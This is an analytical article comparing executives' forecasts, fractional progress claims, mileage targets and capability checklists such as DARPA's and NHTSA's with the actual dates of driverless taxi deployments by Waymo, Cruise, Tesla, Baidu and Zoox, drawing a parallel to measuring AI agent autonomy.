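# Do capability checklists predict when AI systems become fully autonomous?

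## What full autonomy means and when driverless cars arrived

A machine is fully autonomous if, within conditions its makers have stated, it works without a human present or on standby to take over in real time. Engineers have worked on such cars for decades, and for about fifteen years companies have reported their progress to the public in a few standard ways. Executives made fractional progress claims, which stated how much of the work their company had finished. Companies and reviewers kept capability checklists, which marked or scored separate skills or features, such as holding a lane, stopping for a red light, or merging onto a freeway. Test drivers counted the times they had to take the wheel. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in many cities, so we can compare those earlier measures with the dates when cars began driving without a human ready to take over, and see which measures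 predicted them.

The comparison matters beyond cars because developers describe the progress of AI agents in similar terms. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. To fix a fault in a program, for instance, it may search the code, edit it and run the tests. Developers publish how agents score on lists of abilities, how long a task they can finish, and how often people step in. Users want to know when people can stop watching the agents, just as passengers wanted to know when people could stop watching the cars.

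Tesla provided a clear example of this difficulty in January 2026. Alex Roy and several companions rode from Los Angeles to New York in a Tesla running the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, and never had to take over, according to The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors*. The trip took hours longer than earlier attempts and the software was imperfect, but the car covered roughly 3,000 miles, some in bad weather. It is hard to think of a feature list that such a car would fail. Yet when Tesla gave its first robotaxi rides in Austin with no monitor in the car that same month, it still kept the monitors nearby for these short trips. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* described video of them following close behind the taxis in black Teslas.

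Tesla had reason to, because one crossing without a takeover is decent evidence about problems that come up every few hundred miles but almost none about problems that come up every 300,000. A large fleet encounters the rarer problems all the time. Waymo, the self-driving subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, drove 33.3 million miles in California alone between July and September 2026, equivalent to about 11,000 crossings, according to the analysis of state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Roy would probably not have encountered a fault that appears once in a hundred crossings, while Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 110 times in those three months.

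### Levels, conditions and helpers

The standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body that first published it in 2014 and has revised it several times since. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed. At Level 2 it does both, but the person must watch the road throughout and correct it when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 the system still drives only under certain conditions, but it must be able to bring the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong, without help from anyone inside. At Level 5 the system can drive anywhere a competent person could.

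The levels are defined by who has which duty, though people often read them as a ranking of skill. A manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and the scale doesn't measure how often the system fails. The Tesla that crossed the continent was a Level 2 car because the people in it had to watch it all the way. A shuttle that drives round a campus at 15 miles per hour with nobody aboard in charge is at Level 4. Full autonomy therefore begins at Level 4, and a system can reach it by doing something quite modest, provided that nobody has to watch over it.

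Much therefore depends on the stated conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. These are the places, roads, speeds and weather in which a system's designers intend it to work. A domain can include only some of a city's roads. In Dallas, Waymo admitted invited riders from February 2026 and everyone from 4 August, but only on surface streets. Waymo wrote in *From the road* (2026) that driverless testing on the city's freeways would begin soon and would be the last step before it offered those routes to the public. A domain can also shrink. Hubbard recounted that Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and restored access only gradually when it resumed at the end of July.

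Before a company removes the human driver, it tests the car with a safety driver, who sits inside, watches the road and takes control if the system errs. (Tesla calls the people who do a similar job in its taxis safety monitors.) A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during testing, after a failure or for safety. California requires companies that test there to report disengagements. Some records also identify critical disengagements, which the person recording them judged necessary for safety. Relying on that judgement makes the data less reliable, because a nervous driver will sometimes take over when the car would have coped.

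Companies remove the human driver in stages. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon take the specialist out from behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, carrying only its employees at first and the public later. Public service usually opens to invited riders first, then to anyone with the app. Driverless deployment means service to the public with nobody in the car responsible for driving, so it starts with the invited riders. Rider-only miles are those driven with no human driver or safety monitor in the car, and a company starts logging them earlier, when its passengers are still employees.

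Driverless cars still get some help from people elsewhere. This remote assistance ranges from telling a car whether a lane is closed to directing its path around an obstruction. The SAE standard separates it from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes. Under the standard, a car can receive remote assistance and still count as driverless. Not everyone accepts that, and the answer to when full autonomy arrived depends on whether one does.

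### Four possible dates

The earliest candidate is the first trip on public roads without a human driver. Waymo (2020) dates this to October 2015, when Steve Mahan, the retired director of a centre for the blind, rode through Austin in Firefly, a small pod with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. This evidence has the same weakness as Roy's crossing, because it was one trip by one passenger, in a vehicle that Google did not plan to offer to the public that year or the next.

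Five years later, on 8 October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs. This starting date is also debatable, because the company had been carrying a few hundred selected customers without safety drivers since the summer of 2019, under agreements that forbade them to talk about it, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Those rides made up 5 to 10 percent of Waymo's total in 2020 before October. The October 2020 date seems better to measure against, because from then on riders could bring friends, film the trip and complain in public, though 2019 could be chosen as the earliest date on which outsiders rode alone.

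The Phoenix service was also small, covering about 50 square miles, according to Newser's *Waymo Launches Fully Driverless Ride Service* (2020), which cited the Associated Press. Waymo planned to bring back cars with trained operators later that year to serve a larger area, while the driverless cars would operate in the easier part of town.

A third possible date is when service reached ten cities, which is closer to what many people had in mind when they imagined the technology "arriving". Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, when it opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026). But the first riders in those four cities were invited from a waiting list. If a city counts only once anyone can download the app and ride, Waymo reached ten in August at the earliest. Quartz (2026) listed 11 Waymo cities on 8 July, but Waymo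 didn't open Dallas to everyone until 4 August or San Antonio until 14 October, so at most nine were fully open in July.

The last candidate is Level 5, which means driving anywhere a person can. No company offers it. Every driverless service so far has operated only within a set area.

Anybody who forecast "self-driving cars by 2020" was therefore five years late, exactly right, more than five years early or wrong, depending on what "self-driving" meant. Most of the progress measures never specified a meaning. The opening of a public driverless service in a stated area is probably the fairest outcome to test them against, because it shows when a company trusts its system with strangers, and outsiders can date it. Its flaw is that it depends on the company's decision, which can come too soon.

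### How the common meaning shifted

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and professor emeritus at MIT, has posted dated predictions about self-driving cars since 1 January 2018 and scores them every year. In the scorecard for 2025, which Wladawsky-Berger discussed in *The Future of Self-Driving Cars and Robotaxis*, Brooks argued that the meaning of "self-driving car" had changed. Seven years earlier it meant a car that would go wherever its passengers told it to, with no further human input. By 2025 it meant a car with no one in the driver's seat, although in every service so far people watched the cars remotely and occasionally sent them instructions. Brooks calls this "watered down autonomy".

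The older meaning of full autonomy set two conditions, and the industry relaxed both. The first was that the car could go anywhere. Brooks is plainly right about that one, and the verdict in the scorecard was that "full autonomy everywhere is already dead". The second was that no human would help, and here the facts are less clear-cut. At the Phoenix launch, Waymo insisted in *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) that no human driver was controlling its cars, "either in the vehicle or remotely". The Associated Press likewise reported that nobody watching from afar could take over and drive in an emergency. Brooks did not need to dispute that, because a person who never steers can still tell a stuck car what to do. According to a *New York Times* article that Wladawsky-Berger quoted, companies for years avoided mentioning the people who did this.

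Hubbard found in California's data that Waymo's remote staff assisted cars at 161,824 stops in the state between July and September 2026. That is about one stop every 206 miles, or about 4 for every 100 rides. Nearly half of the miles were driven without a rider, so some of the stops must have happened in empty cars, and the share of passengers who experienced one was presumably below 4 percent.

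Whether this undermines the claim to full autonomy depends on what the helper does. A safety driver is there to prevent an imminent collision. A remote assistant who gets a question from a car that has already stopped can't do that, so the car must avoid collisions by itself. This difference seems to be what matters for deciding when a machine can operate without a guard, and by that standard Waymo's service in Phoenix was fully autonomous within its 50 square miles. By Brooks's older definition, no one has achieved full autonomy yet.

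Brooks's other objection holds up better. Driverless taxis were attractive because they would have no driver to pay, but employing remote staff reduces that saving. In Hubbard's figures, the rate of assistance was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, though total miles rose by 18 percent. Two quarters are weak evidence of a trend, but if the rate stays flat, the amount of human help will grow in proportion to the miles driven.

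In the same scorecard, Brooks wrote that Waymo had two years to expand quickly, win business from ordinary taxis and get close to making a profit, or large-scale use of such cars would be dead for a decade or two. At the time, Waymo ran commercial services in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. By September 2026 it was in 15 cities, which seems to meet the condition on expansion but doesn't show whether Waymo is close to making a profit.

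### The record of five companies

Waymo's competitor Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors bought in 2016, began giving the public rides in its driverless cars in February 2022. It started charging for rides that June, after California's utilities regulator gave it a permit. The first paid rides ran late at night in part of the city. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her while pulling over. The state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere within days. General Motors merged Cruise into its driver-assistance work in December 2024.

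Cruise is the main reason to treat a deployment date with care. It began paid driverless service less than two years after Waymo opened in Phoenix. Judged by launch date alone, a forecast that Cruise would launch in 2022 would have been correct, even though the service was no longer running twenty months after its first public rides.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, reached the same stage that summer. It announced in August 2022 that Wuhan and Chongqing had given it permits to carry paying passengers with no safety driver in the car, in set districts during the daytime.

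Zoox, which Amazon owns, took longer because it set out to build a new kind of purpose-built vehicle. It began offering free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and was about to offer them to an early group in San Francisco that November, according to *Waymo removes safety drivers in Miami ahead of 2026 launch*. InsideEVs reported in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* that both services were still pilots in the spring of 2026. Paid rides in Las Vegas followed in August, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*.

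Tesla's driverless service is the hardest to assign a date. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with monitors in the cars' front seats. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that it began offering rides without them on 22 January 2026. Only "a few" of its cars ran that way at first, and other cars followed them, so someone was probably on standby. By September, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, Tesla was running without monitors in six cities and had removed them from most of its taxis outside the San Francisco Bay Area. It kept them in the Bay Area because California's permit rules required it to. James also noted that Tesla had released no detailed safety or disengagement data for the unmonitored rides. Tesla therefore first carried passengers without a monitor in January 2026,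 but did not deploy driverless cars at any scale until some months later.

| Company | Date | What the company did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (then Google) | October 2015 | Carried one passenger through Austin with nobody at the wheel | Waymo |
| Waymo | Summer 2019 | Began driverless rides for a few hundred selected customers near Phoenix | Bloomberg News |
| Waymo | 8 October 2020 | Opened driverless service to the public near Phoenix | Waymo |
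| Cruise | February 2022 | Opened free driverless rides to the public in San Francisco; fares from June | Cruise and the state regulator |
| Baidu | August 2022 | Won permits for paid driverless service in Wuhan and Chongqing | Baidu |
| Cruise | October 2023 | Halted all driverless operations | Wladawsky-Berger (for the year) |
| Zoox | September 2025 | Began free driverless rides in Las Vegas; paid rides from August 2026 | *Waymo removes safety drivers in Miami ahead of 2026 launch*; KSL |
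| Tesla | 22 January 2026 | Gave first rides with no monitor in the car, in Austin, with monitors in following cars | Bloomberg Government; Electrek |
| Waymo | February 2026 | Reached ten metropolitan areas | Waymo |
| Tesla | By September 2026 | Ran taxis without monitors in six cities | James |
| Waymo | 14 September 2026 | Opened in Las Vegas, its fifteenth city | KSL |

### Where driverless cars run in late 2026

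Waymo took its first public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026, which brought its total to 14 cities by its own count (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Other counts differ slightly. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) wrote of 13 metropolitan areas but listed 14 in a table, and would have added San José as a fifteenth. Las Vegas followed on 14 September with a few dozen cars. In *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市*, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) counted Las Vegas as the fifteenth city and mentioned that Waymo had earlier launched and then suspended service in San Antonio.

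Service resumed in San Antonio, and on 14 October Waymo opened it, along with San Diego and Tampa, to anyone with the app. Riders in Tampa and San Diego waited six weeks between the first invitations and general access. In Dallas the wait was more than five months, and in Phoenix more than a year passed between the first driverless rides for selected riders and the public opening. If waits generally get shorter in later cities, a measure that was off by years for the first city might be off by only months for the fifteenth.

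Still more cities are on the way. In October Waymo began driverless testing in downtown Detroit, as Kast and Grainer (2026) reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*. By the end of that month the company had announced that it was preparing for Madrid and Toronto, and it hopes to take its first riders in Toronto in 2028. Nevada has approved as many as 8,000 driverless vehicles for the county around Las Vegas over twelve months, including 5,000 for Tesla and 1,000 for Waymo, according to 商傳媒, though the companies may deploy far fewer.

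Fleet sizes vary widely. According to Bloomberg estimates reproduced by Herger, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars covering 330 square miles in the San Francisco area, about 100 cars covering 50 square miles in Dallas, and a few dozen cars each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The 14 areas in those estimates total about 1,600 square miles. Las Vegas added another 24, and in late October Waymo began adding nearly 250 more across five of its cities. The total is a little under 1,900 square miles, or about 0.05% of US land, but a far larger share of the country's taxi rides begin there.

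## Promised dates and claims to be nearly finished

Executives gave dates for driverless cars years before outsiders had much data on how the cars performed. A date is easy to check once we know what the speaker promised, but speakers often didn't say whether they meant a car that anyone can buy, a taxi that works in one suburb or a demonstration drive. It seems fair to give a promise of "by 2017" until the last day of 2017, and to measure the delay up to December 2026 if nobody has kept the promise yet.

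### Deadlines from Google, Tesla and the carmakers

On 25 September 2012, California's governor went to Google's headquarters to sign a law that let companies test driverless cars in the state. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience that they could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would experience such cars, according to Mountain View Voice (2012). That put the deadline at September 2017, and Waymo opened its public service near Phoenix three years later. But Brin was right if "experience" includes the rides that Waymo had been giving selected Phoenix residents since April 2017 with a monitor in the driver's seat, as Consumer Reports noted. Chea (2012), covering the same event for the Associated Press in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported that Brin predicted the cars would be commercially available within a decade. Waymo's public service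 opened two years before that deadline.

Brin acknowledged that the cars had managed only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, which he called "not good enough", and that the software made the driver take control in construction zones.

In 2015, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, told a conference that his 11-year-old son would take his driving test in four and a half years and that the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" (BBC News' *TED 2015* (2015)). That October, Fortune (2015) reported that Urmson again pointed to four years when asked when people could buy such a car. Google never sold the car, but Urmson had described the date as a goal, so it may be harsh to score it as a forecast.

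In November 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, announced in Lisbon that "fully self-driving cars are here". This was partly true, since Waymo's minivans were already driving around Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, without a test driver (Korosec, 2017, *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*). Waymo (2017) promised to invite members of the public into these driverless minivans "over the next few months". The first of them rode in the summer of 2019, about a year later than that promise suggested, and everybody else had to wait until October 2020. By January 2021 Krafcik was calling the work an "extraordinary grind" (The Next Web, 2021, *Waymo CEO*).

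Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has missed more dates than the others, partly because he has set more. *AGI Has Been Delayed* (Brooks, 2019) quotes a list of his predictions from the website The Ringer. In 2015 Musk said that Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 that people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. Alex Roy's crossing in January 2026 fits the 2016 prediction, but it came eight years late and people watched the road all the way. Tesla gave its first taxi rides without a monitor that same month. Owners still can't sleep while their cars drive. In April 2019 Musk promised "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020, according to Brooks (2020), who had correctly predicted there would be none. In November 2015 Musk said he expected cars without full autonomy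 to be "quite unusual" in 15 to 20 years (Fortune, 2015), a longer forecast that remains open.

Carmakers also missed their promised dates. General Motors announced early in 2018 that its Cruise AV, a car that needed no steering wheel, would be "street-ready" by 2019, according to Hedgeye's *NewsWire* (2021). Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in February 2022. Mark Fields, then head of Ford, promised vehicles by 2021 with no pedals or steering wheel, in which passengers would never have to take control "in a predefined area" (Quartz (2019)). Ford never launched one. Zoox built that kind of vehicle and began carrying the public in it in September 2025, nearly four years after Ford's date. Fields's successor, Jim Hackett, admitted that the industry "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", according to Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?*. Gizmodo reported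 that Wang Jin of Baidu said in 2015 that the company would be selling driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020. Baidu instead got permits for paid driverless taxis, in 2022.

The size of these errors depends heavily on what counts as keeping the promise. If a driverless taxi service in a limited area is enough, Brin, Waymo, Cruise and Baidu were one to three years late, which is not outrageous for a new technology. The promises of a car that people could own and leave to drive itself are five to nine years overdue.

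### Forecasts that were close or too cautious

Honda expected in 2017 to have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020, and its Legend appeared in March 2021. Gizmodo congratulated Honda on missing by only three months, but Level 3 was an easier target than Level 4 because the driver may still have to take over. The consulting firm McKinsey forecast Level 4 more accurately. In a 2017 report that Gizmodo quoted, it said that these vehicles would probably appear within five years, at first in particular areas, and that validating them might take years because they had to handle so many uncommon situations. Waymo opened in Phoenix three years later. McKinsey's precision about areas and levels may not explain its success, because Fields was also precise about the area and still missed.

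By 2019 Urmson was running Aurora, another self-driving company, and thought the cars would take "30 to 50 years" to spread everywhere. Several writers contrasted that estimate with his old hope about his son, but his forecast doesn't deserve its reputation for gloom. In an interview with Slate, which Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quoted, he also expected small-scale deployment within five years, with "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles". He gave the same two-part answer in an interview that Velodyne Lidar published. The five-year forecast looks right, since Waymo opened to the public the following year and had about 1,500 cars by May 2025. The longer one can't fail before 2049. Urmson wasn't consistent, however. In a March 2019 interview, which a reader found and mentioned in a comment on Brooks's 2019 essay, he expected tens of thousands of vehicles within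 five years, which was far too many.

Some people were too pessimistic. In June 2021 Hedgeye, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, told its subscribers that a fully self-driving car might not launch for decades, if ever. By then, the public had been able to ride in driverless taxis in some Phoenix suburbs for eight months. Early in 2024, after California had suspended Cruise, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) suggested that events had "ultimately validated" the sceptics, but Waymo was in 15 cities less than three years later.

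### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks's dated predictions from January 2018 are the most systematic set of forecasts. He marked each one NET (no earlier than), BY, or NIML (not in my lifetime, meaning not before 2050), and promised to keep scoring them for 32 years. Four of them, which he reviewed in Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concern the spread of driverless taxis:

- A service in a major US city with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours would come no earlier than 2022 (the 2026 copy of the table has 2021). Cruise started in San Francisco in February 2022, so the forecast survives with either date.
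- Services in ten major US cities would come no earlier than 2025. Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026.
- Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would come no earlier than 2028. To prove this wrong, Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 cities by the end of 2027.
- A service that picks people up and drops them off anywhere within its area would come no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had one that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early.

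Brooks put the last forecast in a category named "hemming and hawing", for achievements that depend on human help the companies don't disclose, rather than marking it simply wrong. He added that Waymo rarely drops him right at his house. That complaint is fair, but his objection about human help seems weaker than he thought, at least now. He wrote that remote staff were believed to step in every few miles, whereas California's data for the summer of 2026 record one assisted stop every 206 miles.

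The scorecard also makes Brooks's forecasts look better than they are, because a "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the event happens before the stated date. If no American city had a driverless taxi until 2070, all four forecasts would count as correct. A good score therefore shows that Brooks was right to distrust the promises of 2017, but it is weak evidence that he could have predicted the year. He was also too dismissive of Tesla, writing in January 2026 that it was "not on a path to becoming a real service" three weeks before it gave its first rides without monitors.

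| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google, 2012 | People will experience driverless cars within five years | September 2017 | Public service near Phoenix, October 2020 | 3 years late | Mountain View Voice |
| Brin, same day | Commercially available within a decade | September 2022 | As above | 2 years too cautious | Chea |
| Urmson, Google, 2015 | A car to buy in four years | October 2019 | Google never sold one | 7 years late so far | Fortune |
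| Musk, Tesla, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" by 2017 | End of 2017 | Taxi rides without monitors, January 2026; owners must still watch | 8 years late for taxis, 9 so far for owners | Brooks |
| Wang, Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale by 2020 | End of 2020 | Permits for paid driverless taxis, August 2022 | Under 2 years late for taxis, 6 so far for sales | Gizmodo |
| Waymo, 2017 | Public to ride in "the next few months" | About mid-2018 | Selected riders, summer 2019; everyone, October 2020 | 1 to 2 years late | Waymo |
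| Fields, Ford, 2017 | No pedals or wheel, in a set area, by 2021 | End of 2021 | Ford never launched one | 5 years late so far | Quartz |
| Honda, 2017 | Level 3 car by 2020 | End of 2020 | March 2021 | 3 months late | Gizmodo |
| General Motors, 2018 | Cruise AV "street-ready" by 2019 | End of 2019 | Public driverless rides, February 2022 | 2 years late | Hedgeye |
| Brooks, 2018 | City taxi with free choice of stops no earlier than 2032 | None before 2032 | San Francisco, by Brooks's own reckoning in January 2025 | 8 years too cautious | Brooks |
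| Musk, Tesla, 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | End of 2020 | None in 2020 | 6 years late so far | Brooks |
| Urmson, Aurora, 2019 | Small-scale deployment within five years | June 2024 | Phoenix, October 2020 | None | Slashdot |

### Remembered misses and reasons to promise early

Twelve statements can't give the error rate of forecasts in general, because people keep and repeat the ones that failed badly. Brooks has a slide of 20 executives' predictions from a snapshot taken in March 2017. Eighteen of them had fallen due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as fulfilled. Slides like that leave out executives who made less dramatic forecasts. In October 2015, Fortune reported, without naming them, that most auto executives expected a commercial autonomous car to be at least a decade away. Their forecast has held up very well if they meant a car for private buyers, but it was at least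 five years too late if they meant taxis.

Executives also had reasons to name early dates, whatever they believed. Tesla was selling customers software on the prospect that their cars would eventually drive themselves, and Brooks thinks many paid in advance because they hoped to earn money from the car as a taxi. Hedgeye described chief executives in 2018 as daring each other to make the boldest prediction.

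But people inside the companies were just as hopeful, so salesmanship can't fully explain the promises. *Waymo is 99pc of the way to self-driving cars* (Australian Financial Review, 2021, reprinted from Bloomberg Businessweek) describes a former employee who joined Waymo in 2017 and heard that its fleets would be in nine cities within 18 months. Another former employee recalled, "We all assumed it was ready." Reaching nine cities took about seven years longer than predicted.

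Waymo's promises became much more reliable after it had a working service. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as promised, and by the end of February 2026 it had opened all five cities it had promised for that year, at least to invited riders. Tesla, which still had safety monitors in its taxis, kept missing its targets. In October 2025 Musk announced 500 cars for Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was talking about doubling a fleet of about 30. Perhaps companies are much better at predicting when they will repeat something than when they will first achieve it, though two companies are limited evidence.

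### Fractions and their denominators

Other claims stated how much of the work was done. In September 2013, Musk told the *Financial Times* that Tesla should be able to do "90 percent of miles driven within three years" (Ackerman, *Tesla Working Towards 90 Percent Autonomous Car Within Three Years*). A year later, he said that a Tesla would "probably be 90-percent capable of autopilot" in 2015, explaining that he meant 90 percent of a driver's miles, especially on motorways (Ackerman, 2014, *Musk Promises 90% Autopilot for Teslas in 2015, Doesn't Say How*).

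This is a fraction of miles, so its meaning is clear, but it has little to do with full autonomy, because a person can supervise every one of those miles and the easy ones are automated first. Musk understood this in 2013. TweakTown's *Tesla Motors to launch driverless car before 2017* gives the rest of the quotation, in which he called fully autonomous cars "a bridge too far" because the last few percent were "incredibly hard" to get. Two years later he promised complete autonomy by 2017.

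In 2017 Waymo's staff often talked of having solved "99 per cent of the problem", according to the Australian Financial Review, but it isn't clear what they were counting. They could have meant situations on the road, items on a list of features, or lines of code. The reprint's headline changed the claim to being 99 percent of the way to self-driving cars, and its last line referred to cars that work 99 percent of the time, which are two more measures. Google began the project around 2010, so by 2017 about two thirds of the time to Waymo's Phoenix opening had passed, and less than half the time to its expansion to ten cities.

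The remaining problems were often already known. In May 2021, a Waymo taxi came to a row of traffic cones in a construction zone near Phoenix and blocked the road for 14 minutes. Brin had said in 2012 that the cars couldn't handle construction zones.

Sacha Arnoud, a director of engineering at Waymo, said in a 2018 lecture at MIT that the first 90 percent of the technology had taken 10 percent of the time, and that the rest required ten times the initial effort (Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'*). This is more honest than giving only a percentage, because it makes clear that the last 10 percent takes most of the time. But it gives no date unless one knows when Waymo reached 90 percent. If that took one year from 2010, Arnoud's rule puts the finish at about 2020, and if it took two, at about 2030.

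### Tesla's mileage target

After Tesla failed to deliver unsupervised driving to its customers by the end of 2025, Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of real-world data. He had earlier indicated that 6 billion would be enough, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). Tesla publishes a running total of the miles driven by its supervised fleet, so anyone could check what fraction of the target it had reached.

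Tesla's fleet was driving about 14 million miles a day at the start of 2026 and about 29 million by late April, and its total passed 10 billion miles that spring. At those rates, it must have driven roughly 7 billion miles by early January, so Tesla had already passed the old threshold when Musk announced the new one.

Nothing changed for customers when the total reached 10 billion. Their cars could steer, brake and navigate through most trips, but the driver had to watch the road and remained responsible. Musk had by then moved the date for unsupervised driving to the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest. In October, Tesla moved it again, to the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, explained that even this would be less than buyers had expected, because owners would be adding their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet.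 The cars would drive unsupervised only where those taxis already run, in small parts of six metropolitan areas. Tesla also skipped a shareholder question about upgrades for cars with an older onboard computer (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). The product is still named "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, but Tesla dropped the name in Europe after German objections that it was misleading, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

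The target had a well-defined numerator and denominator, but it failed as a forecast because it counted how much driving Tesla had recorded. A fleet can double its mileage without its software becoming any less likely to make a serious mistake. Electrek objected at the time that mileage doesn't show when a system is ready to take responsibility for the driving. The threshold was wrong in both directions. Tesla ran a few taxis without monitors about three months before the fleet reached 10 billion miles. Tesla's customers still have to watch the road, although the fleet has now driven about 16 billion miles if it has kept up its April pace.

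## Lists of driving features and skills

A capability checklist seems like a better measure than Tesla's mileage target because each item is something the car must be able to do. Engineers usually start such a list from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car will operate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a procedure in which testers select the skills needed in that domain from a general library of driving skills and generally write one test scenario for each.

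Every skill also needs conditions and a pass mark. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) distinguishes manoeuvres, behaviours and competencies. Steering left is a manoeuvre. Changing lanes to avoid an obstacle is a behaviour because it has a goal. It becomes a competency only when it has specified conditions and a pass mark, such as rain, a speed of 105 km/h and a target gap of two seconds.

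*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) lists 14 competencies for city driving. In the test for one of them, the car under test drives straight ahead while a second car cuts in from the next lane. The test begins when the second car starts to move sideways and ends when the cars collide or no longer can. Testers can vary the starting gap and speed difference to create many versions of the scenario, so a tick means that the car passed the versions they chose to run.

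### The 2007 Urban Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars on 3 November 2007 at a former air base in Victorville, California. It gave the teams the criteria for their cars in advance. *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007), a post on the blog Nuit Blanche, reproduces them as 31 lines in four tiers, from basic navigation to advanced traffic. Three lines only repeat an earlier tier, which leaves 28 separate requirements, including staying in lane, taking turns at junctions, merging, turning left, and coping with a traffic jam or the loss of GPS.

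The teams reported their progress in the same terms. MIT's *Technical Report — DARPA Urban Challenge* (2007) said in April that its cars had shown "all basic navigation and some basic traffic behaviors". In *Tartan Racing*, the Carnegie Mellon team wrote that its car had most of the basic skills and that more advanced ones "will quickly develop". Those skills did develop quickly. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported that the car, a Chevrolet Tahoe named Boss, won the race and its $2 million first prize. The checklist worked as a forecast of who would do well in Victorville.

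By DARPA's account, 89 teams applied, 11 started the final and six finished. Nobody rode in the cars or steered them remotely. The course was 60 miles long, according to NREC's *Urban Challenge*, and the robots shared it with 30 cars driven by professionals. Officials judged the robots on California's driving rules. The finishers seem to have largely met the list's requirements that day.

The robots in DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge were still a long way from being taxis. A chase car with an emergency stop control followed each one, much as Tesla's staff followed its first unmonitored taxis 18 years later. Officials stopped one robot moments before it drove into a building. MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007) reports that the MIT and Cornell cars collided at low speed while trying to share a lane, and that MIT's car, which still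 came fourth, also had a near head-on crash. The six finishers covered a combined total of about 360 miles, which a human taxi driver might do in a few shifts. DARPA's list also did not include pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Waymo opened its service near Phoenix almost 13 years after the race.

### From 28 competencies to 47

The next important list came from California PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. In a November 2014 paper on how the state should regulate automated driving, its researchers proposed some minimum skills, called behavioural competencies. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, adapted them into a list of 28 in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016. The list covers pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signals, which DARPA's list lacked. Some items are quite demanding, such as responding to members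 of the public who are directing traffic after a crash.

Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (October 2017) reprinted all 28 competencies on NHTSA's list and added 19, including ones for animals, school buses, railway crossings and faded road markings. The commonly reported counts of 28 and 47 are therefore correct, but neither list was meant to be complete. NHTSA called its items an example set, and Waymo described its 47 as a subset of the competencies it tested.

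Waymo did much more than test each skill once. For unprotected left turns, in which the car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, its staff staged dozens of situations on a private track. Some had several lanes of oncoming cars, a large truck blocking the view or a very short green light. Waymo then created hundreds of variations of each situation in a simulator.

Waymo didn't publish any scores, so the date when it satisfied the list is uncertain. But it wrote that its cars, with test drivers aboard, were demonstrating these competencies "daily in real traffic situations", which suggests that it considered the list largely complete by October 2017. Its public service opened three years later. The gap is less than two years if we count its 2019 service for selected customers, and it almost disappears if we count the minivans that Waymo was already running without a test driver in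 November 2017.

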